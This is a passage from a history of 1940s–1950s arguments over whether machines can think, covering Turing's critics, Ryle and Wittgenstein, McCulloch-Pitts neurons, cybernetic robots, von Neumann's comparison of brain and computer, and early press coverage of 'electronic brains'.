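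Mays was right that Jefferson could refuse both of Turing's alternatives. His monkeys, however, are a bad example, because Turing had moved from the sonnet to the oral examination. Monkeys with enough time will type any sonnet, but the reply "It wouldn't scan" has to arrive just after the question. The reply has 16 characters, counting spaces and the apostrophe, so a monkey hitting keys at random on a 30-key typewriter has about a 1 in 4 × 10^23 chance of typing it in 16 keystrokes. A sustained conversation therefore rules out chance, but the answers could still come from the relays, and Mays's argument needed only that possibility.

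Turing cared about causes as well. In 1951 he said it would be easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that they built up a structure its makers had planned, but that this would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. Abramson argues from remarks like this that Turing never meant to define thinking as behaviour, and took good performance as a sign of something inside the machine. If so, Turing and Mays disagreed about which causes matter, since Turing wanted the machine to produce its answers in a way its makers had not laid down, while Mays wanted it to have feelings.

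Mays did not explain how anyone could find out whether a machine had feelings. He relied on indirect knowledge of other people's minds, which is most obviously explained as an analogy. When I burn my hand, I feel pain and cry out. Other people have bodies like mine and cry out when burned, so I conclude that they feel pain too. The analogy is much weaker for a machine that behaves like me but has a different body and history. A defender of Jefferson could therefore consistently trust people's behaviour and distrust the machine's, and Turing's article contains no answer to this.

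Until Turing's time, everything that talked sensibly was human, so nobody had needed to ask whether talk or the body was better evidence of feeling. This weakens a reply Turing could have made, that people knew one another's feelings long before they knew anything about nerves, and that they believe their friends without checking for a brain.

### Two vocabularies

Mays also thought that Turing and Jefferson were "speaking two different languages", a physical one of valves, circuits and programs and a psychological one of consciousness, free will, desire and decision. According to Mays, Turing defined thinking in the physical language but kept borrowing words from the psychological one without redefining them. Turing's machines made decisions, received punishments, did homework and deliberately introduced mistakes. Mays said this made him think of somebody balancing a calculating machine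 on his knee and chastising it. He wondered whether punishing the machine meant anything more than switching off its power.

This complaint is unfair about "punishment", which Turing had redefined without reference to feeling, but it is fairer about "deliberately" and "decide".

Mays argued that psychological language cannot be translated into physical language. A man does not contradict himself if he says he has a pain in his left molar when the dentist finds nothing wrong with the tooth. Physicists say that middle C is a vibration of 256 cycles a second, but they could discover this only because people could recognise the note by ear and measure the vibration without listening to it. Similarly, people know what pain is before they learn which behaviour goes with it. This connection is also much looser than the one between the note and the vibration, so behaviour makes a feeling probable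 but never certain.

Turing did not need a guarantee, since even a probable conclusion about the machine would have been remarkable. But Mays's example suggests a further difficulty. People learn which behaviour goes with pain from cases in which somebody both feels the pain and can observe the behaviour. Nobody has been in that position with a machine, so nobody knows whether the same connection holds for machines.

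Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, agreed with part of each side. He concluded in *From Mechanism to Mind* that an artificial organism could in principle pass any behavioural test of mentality, but that passing would not guarantee it had a mind. He suggested that mental and physical descriptions may be complementary ways of describing the same person. Mays's two vocabularies would then be compatible. A physical account of a machine that leaves out feeling would not show that the machine has none, because a physical account of a man's nerves leaves it out too.

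Some of the disagreement was about words. Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Mays replied that what matters is how people use the words now. He looked up "machine" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which contrasts a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will", and this makes "machines can think" sound like a contradiction. Jefferson had similarly said that when people claim that "wireless valves think, we may despair of language".

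A dictionary records how people have used a word, though, and does not show what a machine can do. Only a few years before, the word "computer" had meant a person. Mays saw that a new kind of object might need a new name, and he proposed "robot" for a device that behaves outwardly like a person but has no inner life.

People still disagree about whether this way of talking is a mistake. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* traces the misuse of language about computers back to Babbage, while *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) sides with Turing against his critics.

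### Ryle and the ghost in the machine

Mays believed in private mental events and admitted that this might seem old-fashioned. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle had attacked the picture of a person as a body with a hidden mind inside it, which he called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". He thought the picture rested on a mistake about what kind of thing a mind is. He compared it to the mistake of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is, as if it were another building rather than the way they are all organised. Likewise, Ryle argued, the mind is not another thing alongside what a person does and can do.

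Ryle's view is awkward for Jefferson. On this view, a poet who writes a sonnet with care is doing one thing in a particular way. She tries out words, notices a bad rhyme, and can say why she changed a line. Ryle rejected the picture in which hidden thoughts come first and cause the visible writing. If he is right, the oral examination tests the poet's thinking directly, rather than looking for clues to something behind it. Turing would have welcomed this view, and Ryle, as editor of *Mind*, published Turing's article.

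But Ryle did not conclude that people are machines or that machines could think. He believed that the fear of mechanism and the belief in a ghost came from the same mistake, since people had invented the ghost to explain why a human body is not just clockwork. Without the ghost, nobody has to choose between the ghost and mechanism. A man "might, after all, be a sort of animal, namely, a higher mammal", Ryle wrote, adding that it would be a further bold step to suppose that he is a man. Rejecting the ghost removes one objection to thinking machines, but it does not show that any machine has the abilities for which people call somebody intelligent.

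Mays even used Ryle against Turing. He cited Ryle's remark that inventing machines is not copying things found in lifeless nature, and concluded that a machine is an inferior sort of organism, built for a single set of functions. He thought it neither flattering nor scientific to describe a human being in those terms.

### Wittgenstein

Ludwig Wittgenstein, an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, argued with Turing about mathematics when Turing attended his lectures in 1939. Mays called digital computers "electrified pieces of Wittgensteinian logic". He was referring to the logic of Wittgenstein's early book, the *Tractatus*, which describes a world of separate facts and builds every statement out of simple ones. Wittgenstein had given up that view long before 1950. In a 1947 note about Turing's machines he wrote, "These machines are humans who calculate." Turing had modelled his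 imaginary machine of 1936 on a person doing calculations.

In the *Blue Book*, dictated to his students in 1933 and 1934, Wittgenstein said that "a machine thinks" sounds somehow nonsensical, as if one had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death, he imagines somebody protesting that a machine surely cannot think, and denies that this is an empirical statement. He says that people call something thinking only if it is a human being or like one, though they also say it of dolls and spirits.

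On this view Jefferson was wrong to imply that a neurosurgeon might know that no mechanism feels, because "no mechanism feels" does not report a discovery. Turing was also wrong if he thought that a successful experiment in fifty years' time would prove the opposite. But Wittgenstein did not say how much like a human being a thing must be, and he remarked that the human body comes as close as possible to being a machine that thinks. He would probably not have thought a teleprinter enough, since it does not transmit most of what makes people see someone as being in pain, such as a face, a groan or a clutched arm.

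Wittgenstein argued against the idea that words for feelings get their meaning from something private. He imagined that everyone has a box and calls whatever is in it a beetle, and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might all contain different things, and some might be empty, yet people could still use the word "beetle" with one another. The thing in the box would then have nothing to do with what the word means. If "pain" worked like that, the private feeling would have nothing to do with its meaning either. Mays had written that when a man says he has toothache, his words stand for "a privacy of experience" which people refuse to attribute to machines. Wittgenstein's argument is a difficulty for that account.

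Wittgenstein's view of other minds does not support Turing's polite convention either. People can choose not to follow a convention, but nobody who sees a man trapped under a car chooses whether to treat him as being in pain. "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul," Wittgenstein wrote, and he denied that this attitude was an opinion that the man has a soul. Ryle and Wittgenstein both rejected the hidden inner object that Jefferson's argument seems to depend on, but neither took this as a reason to believe in thinking machines.

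### Jefferson's postscript

In 1960, a year before his death, Jefferson added a postscript to the lecture, which is quoted in Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*. He wrote that his had been the first paper by a neurologist on the new machines, and called it "a protest against jumping to conclusions". He remembered Turing as a friend who "believed passionately" that computers had all but solved the problem of mind and brain at a stroke. In print, Turing had been more modest and left the mysteries of consciousness unsolved. Jefferson also recalled Turing's joke about the sonnet, which had changed a little in eleven years. In his new version, a machine might not write a sonnet that Jefferson could understand, but would soon write one that another computer might enjoy.

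## Comparing the computer with the brain

A universal machine can imitate another machine without resembling it, so Turing's published case for thinking machines did not depend on any likeness between the computer and the brain. But other scientists thought that nerves and computers worked on the same principles, and physiologists could test that claim.

### Nerve cells that do logic

A nerve cell, or neuron, receives signals from other cells. If the signals are strong enough, it fires, sending an electrical pulse along a fibre to further cells. The pulse is all-or-none, meaning that a stronger stimulus may make the cell fire more often but does not make each pulse bigger. Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and physiologist in Chicago, and Walter Pitts, a logician of about twenty, used this fact in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) to treat the firing of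 a neuron as a statement that is either true or false.

In their model time passes in equal steps. A neuron fires at one step if enough of the neurons that excite it fired at the step before, but a single pulse from a neuron that inhibits it will stop it. The wiring never changes. Three simple arrangements then do the work of logical words:

- A neuron with two inputs that needs only one pulse fires if the first *or* the second fired.
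- A neuron that needs two pulses fires if the first *and* the second fired.
- A neuron that one input excites and the other inhibits fires if the first fired *and not* the second.

McCulloch and Pitts used a network of model neurons to explain an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there feels cold. In their network, C is the skin's receptor for cold, and neuron R fires one step after C. Neuron D fires if R fired and C did not at the step before, meaning the cold has just stopped. The neuron for feeling heat fires one step after D. The neuron for feeling cold fires if R and C both fired at the step before.

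| Step | Firing after a one-step touch | Firing after a two-step touch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | R | C, R |
| 3 | D | R, "cold" |
| 4 | "hot" | D |
| 5 | none | "hot" |

The net correctly produces only heat for the brief touch and starts with cold for the longer one. But it also gives a flash of heat after the longer touch, although McCulloch and Pitts said the sensation was only of cold. Adding one neuron that fires a step after R and inhibits D would fix this.

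McCulloch and Pitts showed that a net of simplified neurons without loops can be built to detect any pattern of pulses over a fixed period, provided the pattern can be stated exactly. Nets with loops can do more, because a pulse can go round a loop indefinitely and so keep a record that something once happened. McCulloch and Pitts added that a net with a tape to read and write on can compute the same numbers as Turing's imaginary machine of 1936. They believed that a real neuron's threshold varies continuously and that learning changes the brain permanently, and they offered their unchanging nets as formal equivalents, not as a factual explanation.

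### What the theorem left open

Von Neumann had used these simplified neurons in his EDVAC report. He returned to them in September 1948 in a lecture at the Hixon symposium on the brain in Pasadena, California, which was published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He said that people had often described some activity of the nervous system completely and claimed that no mechanism could perform it. He argued that the theorem ended such claims, because a finite net can do anything that somebody can put "completely and unambiguously into words".

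Von Neumann thought it was still an open question whether the net would fit inside a skull, and whether people could put all their behaviour into words. He gave the example that it is easy to describe how an organism might recognise triangles with straight sides. One can then add triangles with curved sides, with gaps in the sides, or with no outline and only some shading inside. The list keeps growing, it becomes unclear what belongs on it, and triangles are a tiny part of what people mean when they say that two things look alike. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of visual likeness might be the wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain.

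Ralph Gerard, a physiologist in the audience, asked whether there was a catch. Von Neumann admitted that a net designed from a description of everything a person does might be too large for the physical universe. His view partly resembles Polanyi's belief that nobody can specify a mind. But von Neumann thought the difficulty was the length of the description, and that a machine wired like the brain would avoid it.

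### Feedback

Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) added feedback as a second likeness. In a steam engine's governor, for example, the engine turns a shaft with two hanging balls, which swing outwards as the speed rises and partly close the throttle. If a heavy load slows the engine, the balls drop and the throttle opens again. McCulloch, in *Machines That Think and Want*, argued that purpose is just negative feedback of this sort, because purposeful acts, and only those, stop when they reach their goal.

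During the war, Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Engineers knew that a badly adjusted feedback system overcorrects one way, then the other, and may swing back and forth for ever. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether anything similar happened to people. Rosenblueth knew of patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, whose hands swing uncontrollably when they reach for something. This was good evidence for the comparison, because engineering theory had led Wiener to a medical condition he had not heard of.

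British scientists thought they had arrived at the ideas of cybernetics before Wiener. In 1943 the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik argued that the brain builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events (Husbands, Holland and Wheeler, *The Mechanical Mind in History*, 2008). In 1949 the neurologist John Bates founded a dining club, the Ratio Club, for people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Its members included Turing and the builders of the two best-known cybernetic machines, Ross Ashby and Grey Walter. The Soviet press, meanwhile, denounced cybernetics as a false science.

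### The homeostat

Ashby was a psychiatrist at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester. He completed his homeostat in 1948, using war-surplus bomb controls. It had four boxes, each with a swinging magnet whose position affected the currents that moved all four magnets. The machine was stable when all the magnets came to rest near the middle. If one swung too far, a switch in its box moved on and gave the box new electrical settings, which Ashby had chosen with a table of random numbers. The switches kept moving until they reached a stable combination. Ashby could then reverse a connection, or tie two magnets together with a rod, and the machine would search until it settled again.

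The homeostat found its own way of coping with changes that Ashby had not planned for, which few machines of the time could do, but it did so by trial and error. Each switch had 25 positions, so four boxes had 390,625 combinations, and twenty boxes would have had about 10^28. Ashby recognised that searching so many combinations would take too long, and concluded that a brain must consist of loosely connected parts that can adapt separately.

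In 1946 Turing wrote to Ashby and advised him to program the ACE to imitate a special machine instead of building one. This suggestion follows from universality.

### The tortoises

Grey Walter studied the brain's electrical rhythms at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. He wanted to build a working model, but could not use ten thousand million parts, so he asked how much behaviour a few richly connected parts could produce. He calculated that 1,000 elements could be connected in about 10^300,000 ways. (Each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of elements can be connected or not, which gives 2^999,000.) Even two elements can be related in seven ways: neither is active, only the first is active, only the second is active, both are active independently, the first drives the second, the second drives the first, or each drives the other.

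Walter and his wife Vivian built two mechanical tortoises with two valves each, called Elmer and Elsie, and showed them to the press in December 1949. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, explains how they worked. A light-sensitive cell faced the same way as the front wheel and turned with it, and the tortoise's shell closed a switch when it bumped into something. The result was four kinds of behaviour:

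- In the dark, the steering motor turned constantly while the tortoise crept forward, so it explored the floor in loops.
- In moderate light, the steering stopped and it drove towards the lamp.
- In very bright light, the steering started again and it turned away.
- If its shell touched an obstacle, it alternately pushed and turned until it was free.

Elsie could also recharge herself. A bright lamp in her hutch repelled her while her batteries were full and attracted her when they were low. Each tortoise had a small headlamp that lit only when the steering motor was running. In front of a mirror, the reflected light stopped the motor, which turned off the headlamp. Without the reflection, the motor started again and the headlamp came back on, so the tortoise jigged about. Walter remarked that people might take this behaviour in an animal as a sign of self-awareness.

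Grey Walter could equally have concluded that behaviour like that of his robot tortoises is poor evidence of self-awareness, since their circuit explains it completely. Press coverage also exaggerated what the machines could do. One newspaper reported that they could climb stairs. Holland studied a BBC newsreel of 1950 and found that one tortoise failed to escape from obstacles, that part of the film ran at double speed, and that somebody had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering so that she would go straight to her hutch. The tortoises did show that behaviour can look purposeful when its cause is very simple. This is useful for understanding animals, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could reason.

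### Von Neumann's figures

In the same Hixon lecture, von Neumann compared neurons with the valves of a computer. He returned to the comparison, this time including transistors, in *The Computer and the Brain*, which was unfinished when he died in February 1957 and was published in 1958.

| | 1948 lecture | 1958 book |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 10^10 | 10^10 or a little more |
| Switching parts in a computer | 10^4 | 10^4 |
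| Neuron's advantage in size and energy | 10^9 | 10^8 to 10^9 |
| Computer part's advantage in speed | over 10^3 | 10^4 to 10^5 |
| Neuron's overall advantage | 10^6 | 10^4 |

The last line is the neurons' advantage in size and energy divided by their disadvantage in speed, as an estimate of how much more work they can do than artificial parts that take up the same space or use the same power. ENIAC weighed 30 tons and consumed 150 kilowatts, and its valves could hold only about 700 bits of numbers. The brain uses about 10 watts by von Neumann's estimate. He traced most of the difference in size to the space in which a valve controls its current. That space was about a millimetre deep, while he put the wall of a nerve cell at about a thousandth of a millimetre, and a thousandfold difference in length makes a billionfold difference in volume.

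These figures gave good reason to doubt that a computer of 1948 could do what a brain does. As the last line of the table suggests, they were not a reason to doubt that later computers could, because the neuron's advantage had shrunk a hundredfold in less than ten years. By modern counts, the brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a single chip can now hold a similar number of transistors.

Von Neumann was more interested in how the two were organised. Neurons are small and slow, so he expected a brain to do many things at once, while a computer has fewer but faster parts and does things one after another. Neither can simply copy the other's arrangement, because some steps need the results of earlier ones, and a machine that works serially needs more memory to store its intermediate results. He roughly estimated the brain's own memory at 2.8 × 10^20 bits, 280,000 times Turing's highest estimate,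 on the assumption that nobody ever truly forgets anything.

### Errors

The brain and the computer also deal with faults differently. Von Neumann estimated that nerves fire about 10^20 times in a lifetime. The body copes with their failures by itself. In a computer one wrong digit can ruin the result, so engineers designed machines to stop at the first error and make it obvious, a caution von Neumann attributed to ignorance.

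He gave an example of how unreliable parts can make a reliable whole. A machine that makes one error in 10^10 operations will make about 100 errors on a problem that takes 10^12, so it is useless. But three such machines can be connected so that they compare their results after each operation and continue with the majority's answer. This fails only if two machines go wrong on the same operation. The chance of that is 3 × 10^-20 for each operation, or about one in 33 million for the whole problem.

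The biologist Paul Weiss objected that this works only for faults that the designer has foreseen, whereas animals recover from injuries that neither evolution nor any person could have prepared them for. Von Neumann replied that a designer needs to foresee only the general kind of fault. For example, armour that resists impacts up to a certain strength will resist them from any gun, even one invented later.

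Von Neumann also noticed that nerves send numbers by how often they fire, while computers send them as digits. A nerve that signals blood pressure might fire 125 times a second when the pressure is high and 71 times when it is lower. Sending a number of about a million by counting takes a million pulses, while binary needs only twenty digits. But losing one pulse in a million hardly matters, while losing one binary digit can change the number completely. The nerves' method is more reliable but less precise. Von Neumann thought that nerves work to two or three decimal places, and he knew of no computer that could do complicated work at that level. Because errors grow in a long calculation, he inferred that the brain uses far fewer steps in sequence than a computer does. The retina, for instance, reorganises an image in only three steps. He concluded that the brain's "language" is not the language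 of mathematics.

Von Neumann accepted that nerves look digital at first sight but thought the computer was a poor guide to the brain. He wanted a new logic that would account for the length of a calculation and the chance of error, and he doubted that anyone could build much more complicated machines without it. He was wrong about that, largely because transistors were so much more reliable than valves that engineers could keep treating errors as rare accidents.

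### The brain as a whole

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, argued against the comparison using evidence from damaged brains. He had spent about thirty years teaching rats to run mazes and then removing parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. How much a rat forgot depended mainly on how much cortex he had removed, and hardly at all on which part. In 1950 he joked that "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible". His findings were hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain stores memories in numbered positions, as a computer does, because damage to such a store should destroy some memories completely and leave the rest intact.

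At the Hixon symposium, Lashley told von Neumann that one never finds precision in an organism. A person can estimate at a glance how many books are on a shelf, with some error, but needs much longer to count them. "As a digital machine the organism is inefficient," he said, adding that this is why people build computing machines. McCulloch brought up Vega, who had calculated tables of logarithms to thirteen places with only about 430 errors. Lashley replied that this was a long series of simple steps, none of which needed much accuracy.

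The Gestalt psychologists also thought the brain worked as a whole. They noted, for example, that people recognise a tune in a different key although every note has changed. Wolfgang Köhler, who also spoke at the symposium, proposed that when people see a shape, an electric field with a corresponding form spreads across the brain tissue.

McCulloch answered both the example of the chord and the theory of electric fields. A machine can recognise a chord in any key if it first moves the chord to a standard position. If the notes of the piano are numbered in order, a chord on notes 1, 5 and 8 and the same chord on notes 3, 7 and 10 both become 0, 4 and 7 when the machine subtracts the lowest note. In 1947 he and Pitts had designed nerve nets that did something similar by averaging over all possible positions. Against the fields, he cited experiments in which surgeons cut a grid of lines two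 millimetres apart through the part of the cortex that deals with touch, without destroying the sense of touch. Lashley did not believe in the fields either. In 1951 he and two colleagues laid strips of gold foil on a monkey's visual cortex, which should have short-circuited any field, but the monkey could still tell shapes apart.

The evidence that the brain works as a whole therefore counted against the view that it is a machine with a separate place for each memory, but not against the view that it is a machine. Clark and Farley's simulated network of 1954 kept working after they had destroyed a tenth of its units, and so behaved a little like Lashley's rats.

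### Where is memory?

At the Manchester seminar of October 1949, J. Z. Young described his experiments on octopuses. An octopus normally remembers a simple trick for eight to ten days. If Young cut out a certain group of cells, the animal remembered for only five or six minutes. Newman asked whether this supported the idea of stores of electric charge, like those in the Manchester computer. Jefferson said that nobody had any idea where the stores were, and that memory survives the removal of part of the brain. When Newman insisted that there must be a limit to how much one could remove, Jefferson agreed, but asked what the last remaining cells had been doing in the meantime.

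Young concluded that storage in the brain seems to be "in the whole, and not in any particular part", although his own work on octopuses suggests that some parts matter much more than others. Newman proposed that physiologists start with a model they know to be wrong, as the early atomic theorists did when they treated atoms as billiard balls. Young and Jefferson agreed, though Jefferson later complained that many models are not worth making because their results are known in advance. Turing suggested a machine containing models of neurons, and asked Young what could serve as a model cell. The meeting ended with Turing and Young discussing diagrams.

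Jefferson and Young were right that nobody knew how the brain stores memories. In his last, unfinished book, von Neumann still wrote that people were as ignorant of the nature and place of memory as the Greeks, who had located the mind in the diaphragm. Without that knowledge, nobody could show either that the brain stores things as a computer does or that a computer could not remember as well as a brain.

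### Nerves are not discrete

Turing himself raised the most general objection of this kind in 1950. "The nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine," he wrote, because a small error about the size of a pulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing pulse. One might conclude that a machine with separate states cannot imitate the nervous system.

He replied that the two kinds of machine do differ, but that an interrogator in the imitation game could not exploit the difference. He compared a digital computer with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that represents numbers by continuous quantities, such as how far a disc has turned. Its answers are slightly inaccurate, and no digital computer could predict them exactly. But a computer could give the right *sort* of answer. If somebody asks for the value of π, which is about 3.1416, the computer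 can choose at random:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 |

The computer could draw a number from 1 to 100 and type 3.12 for 1 to 5, 3.13 for 6 to 20, 3.14 for 21 to 75, and so on. An interrogator would find it very hard to tell which machine had typed the answers.

Turing's reply to the argument from continuity works because a continuous machine is never perfectly exact. Von Neumann pointed out that the best mechanical analysers were accurate to about one part in 10,000 or 50,000, and that a digital machine can beat this by carrying more digits. Any finer detail in the analyser is random disturbance, which the computer can replace with random disturbance of its own. If the same is true of nerves, continuity is not a separate reason for thinking that a computer can't imitate a brain. But the computer would need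 the right probabilities, which nobody knew for a brain, and someone would still have to find the program.

Von Neumann added that a valve is also a continuous device, which engineers treat as a switch because they use it only where it behaves like one. He thought one could treat a neuron the same way, with some caution. He pointed out that many processes in the body are mixed. For example, the nerves that report blood pressure send separate pulses, but the pressure itself varies continuously.

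Turing called the fact that nerves and modern computers are both electrical "a very superficial similarity", though people often thought it important. He pointed out that Babbage's Analytical Engine was entirely mechanical yet equivalent to an electronic computer, that some computers stored their numbers as sound, and that chemistry matters at least as much as electricity in the nervous system. He thought anyone seeking a real likeness should look for "mathematical analogies of function" rather than a physical resemblance.

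### The Paris meeting of 1951

A conference on "calculating machines and human thought" in January 1951 gave mathematicians, engineers and physiologists a chance to settle some of this together. Louis Couffignal, who directed a calculating laboratory in Paris, organised it. About 270 people came, some forty of them from Britain. Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby, Walter, Aiken, Hartree, Wilkes, Williams and Kilburn all attended. *A Meeting that Missed its Mark* (Carpenter, 2018) describes the conference and examines why so little came of it.

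The first of the three sessions covered new machines and the second numerical mathematics. The third, which Carpenter calls a mish-mash, was about machines, logic and the nervous system. Gonzalo Torres-Quevedo showed his father's chess-playing machine of 1911. Walter presented his tortoises and Ashby his homeostat. McCulloch compared the brain with calculating machines and stressed how much the brain does in parallel. A professor of medicine from Marseilles spoke mainly about Plato and Descartes. Couffignal closed with analogies between circuits and brain structures, and the only large computer he mentioned was ENIAC.

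Turing did not attend, as he was waiting for the Ferranti computer and starting work on how living things get their shape. Only one speaker mentioned him, in passing, and nobody discussed his article of three months earlier. Carpenter thinks the main problem was that most participants did not see the importance of the stored program. Wilkes described what EDSAC had already done and how its users shared subroutines (ready-made pieces of program), but the printed proceedings record no discussion of his talk. Couffignal's planned computer had no stored program, and the project collapsed after the firm building it went bankrupt in 1952. Carpenter also suspects that language was a barrier, since the proceedings are in perfect French and many of the speakers cannot have been fluent.

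He admits that this is easy to say with hindsight. A better understanding of stored programs would have helped the discussion of machines, but the physiologists still would not have known where memories are or how nerves encode what people see. Carpenter gives another reason for the confusion. So little was known about the brain, and digital computers were so new, that anyone who discussed them together was almost bound to be confused. The science journalist Pierre de Latil, who was in the audience, gained more from the meeting than most of the scientists. His popular book on cybernetics, published in 1953, was a great success. The historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn credits the conference with helping to establish numerical analysis in French universities. That was the subject of its second session, which did not deal with thought.

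## Press, employers, religion and politics

The scientists at the Paris meeting had thought about brains and machines, but most other people came across the comparison in newspaper headlines. Some people rejected it for reasons that had little to do with the arguments. They had a profession to protect or a product to sell, or they feared its effect on religion or politics. Such motives do not make their view false, and a salesman who called the computers of 1950 stupid may well have been right. But the motives help explain why people held the view so firmly and why it spread.

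### "Thinks Faster than Einstein"

The phrase "electronic brain" reached the public with ENIAC. On 14 February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania showed the machine to reporters. Arthur Burks, who ran the demonstration, told them he was going to add 5,000 numbers together and pressed a button. ENIAC finished in a second, before they had looked up. It then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds. The shell would have taken 30 seconds to land, and a human computer would have needed three days to do the calculation.

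Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, studied the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five magazine articles from 1946 and 1947. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* ran the headline "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". Another paper called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein", and the *New York Post* joked that the machine would not look after the baby yet. Martin argues that such language shaped what people believed about computers for decades.

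Her own list is less lopsided than that suggests. Of the 36 headlines about ENIAC she prints, ten contain the word "brain" and two describe the machine as thinking. She files eleven under "calculator or computer". The cuttings come from papers that lawyers gathered for a patent case, so they may not be a fair sample.

The War Department told reporters that ENIAC did not replace original human thinking. Mauchly, one of its designers, said the same to the *Baltimore Sun*, and he wrote to a school algebra student that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". The same newspapers therefore printed the claim that computers think and the official denial on the same day. The builders still gained from the excitement. Martin thinks the organisers wanted to answer several experts who had called ENIAC a waste of money, and to win public support for the next machine,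 the EDVAC.

### Hartree's protest

Douglas Hartree, who had tried ENIAC himself, described it in *Nature* on 12 October 1946 as "an electronic calculating machine". On 1 November *The Times* ran an article headed "An Electronic Brain". Hartree's letter of protest appeared six days later, under a heading that included the words "No Substitute for Thought". He said he wrote to the newspaper because the phrase "electronic brain" would mislead the layman.

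Hartree was correcting the government as well as journalists. On 6 November the department in charge of the NPL had announced Turing's planned computer, the ACE, in a press release saying the laboratory had designed "a New Automatic Brain". Hartree disliked the builders' own vocabulary too. In a passage of his 1949 book that Mays quotes, he warned that words such as "memory", "choice" and "judgment" may cause misunderstanding when people apply them to mechanisms.

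Hartree's protest may have been a defence of a new profession, though he did not give this as his reason. He had a good deal to lose if computers were ridiculed. Earlier in 1946, according to Gonçalves, he had played a key part in the Royal Society's decision to pay for Newman's computing laboratory at Manchester. Anyone who thought they had paid for a brain would be disappointed with a machine for solving equations. On ENIAC's 25th anniversary, the *New York Times* reported that the computer had been less useful than some of its supporters had expected.

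Turing feared that computer experts might resist automation to protect their own jobs. In his London lecture of 1947 he divided those who would work with the ACE into its masters, who plan the calculations, and its servants, who feed it with cards. He expected the machine to take over the work of both in time. The masters might refuse to let this happen, he said, by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". He called this a very real danger. He was talking about the future and named nobody, so the remark is not evidence that anyone had done this.

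### *Giant Brains*

Edmund Berkeley, an American who had worked in insurance, spent ten months at Howard Aiken's Harvard laboratory while he was in the navy and knew the machines well. Like the newspapers, he called them brains. *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (Berkeley, 1949) was the first popular book on computers, and it used the word "brain" throughout. In the first chapter, Berkeley asked whether machines can think and answered yes. Mauchly, who had told reporters that ENIAC did not replace thinking, was among the experts who checked the chapters on existing machines.

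Berkeley's argument starts from ignorance. Nobody can yet observe how a brain thinks, he wrote, so we have to define thinking by the behaviour that we call thinking. He gave three examples and matched each with a machine:

- A person adds 12 and 8. The Harvard machine adds two numbers of 23 digits in three-tenths of a second.
- A person reads a signpost and takes the left or right fork. A machine that Bell Laboratories built, and that the US Army was using at Aberdeen in Maryland, can test whether a number is bigger than 3 and continue in one of two ways.
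- A person looks up 305 Main Street on a map of Kalamazoo. The same machine could store the map as a list of blocks and search it.

He concluded that a machine can calculate, conclude and choose, and that "a machine, therefore, can think".

Berkeley's argument applies to too many machines. A slot machine that sends large coins one way and small coins another also compares and chooses. Berkeley even used an ordinary office adding machine as an example, so by his standard machines had been thinking since the nineteenth century. A year later Turing set a far harder test, which no existing machine could pass. A reader who was sure that an adding machine does not think could reject Berkeley's conclusion without considering Turing's.

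Berkeley also wanted people to build a thinking machine at home. His third chapter describes one called Simon, which could handle only the numbers 0 to 3. The historian Thomas Haigh calls Simon a minimal definition of a thinking machine. He adds that a kit called GENIAC, advertised as an "Electronic Brain", was on sale from 1955. Berkeley hoped that many readers would disagree with him, because he thought tolerant disagreement was good for science.

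### A schoolboy's essay

The NPL, Turing's employer, is famous for dismissing his work on thinking machines, which it had earlier supported. In a 1946 radio talk its director, the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, explained that Turing had worked out "how far a machine could be imagined which would imitate processes of thought". In July 1947 Darwin asked his superiors to give Turing a year's leave in Cambridge. He wrote that the machine had so far been planned for work like that of the lower parts of the brain, and that Turing wanted to see what it could do for the higher ones: "could a machine be made that could learn by experience?" Darwin added that this work was theoretical and "better done away from here".

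Darwin is supposed to have called Turing's report, "Intelligent Machinery", a schoolboy's essay and unfit to publish. The story appears to rest on what people who had known Turing remembered long afterwards, so neither the exact words nor Darwin's reasons are certain. He may have disliked the thesis, or the jokes. The report also contains mistakes, including an impossible figure for the ACE's operations and a false claim about what the networks it describes could do. Turing had spent the year on half pay from the laboratory and resigned in May 1948, before he finished the report, which is unlikely to have made Darwin more generous.

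The effect is easier to establish than the motive. The report first appeared in print in 1968, in a collection of papers on cybernetics, fourteen years after Turing's death. Until then his trainable networks were almost unknown. Darwin does not deserve all the blame, since Turing was free to publish a version from Manchester. In 1950 Turing published his ideas about teaching a machine but left out the networks.

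### Obedient machines for sale

Companies that sold computers had to persuade customers whose staff feared the machines. According to the historians Martin Campbell-Kelly and William Aspray, whose account Mangrum repeats in *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?*, IBM's president, Thomas Watson Sr., wanted to call one of the company's early machines a "calculator". A "computer" had always been a person, and he feared the word would make people think of unemployment.

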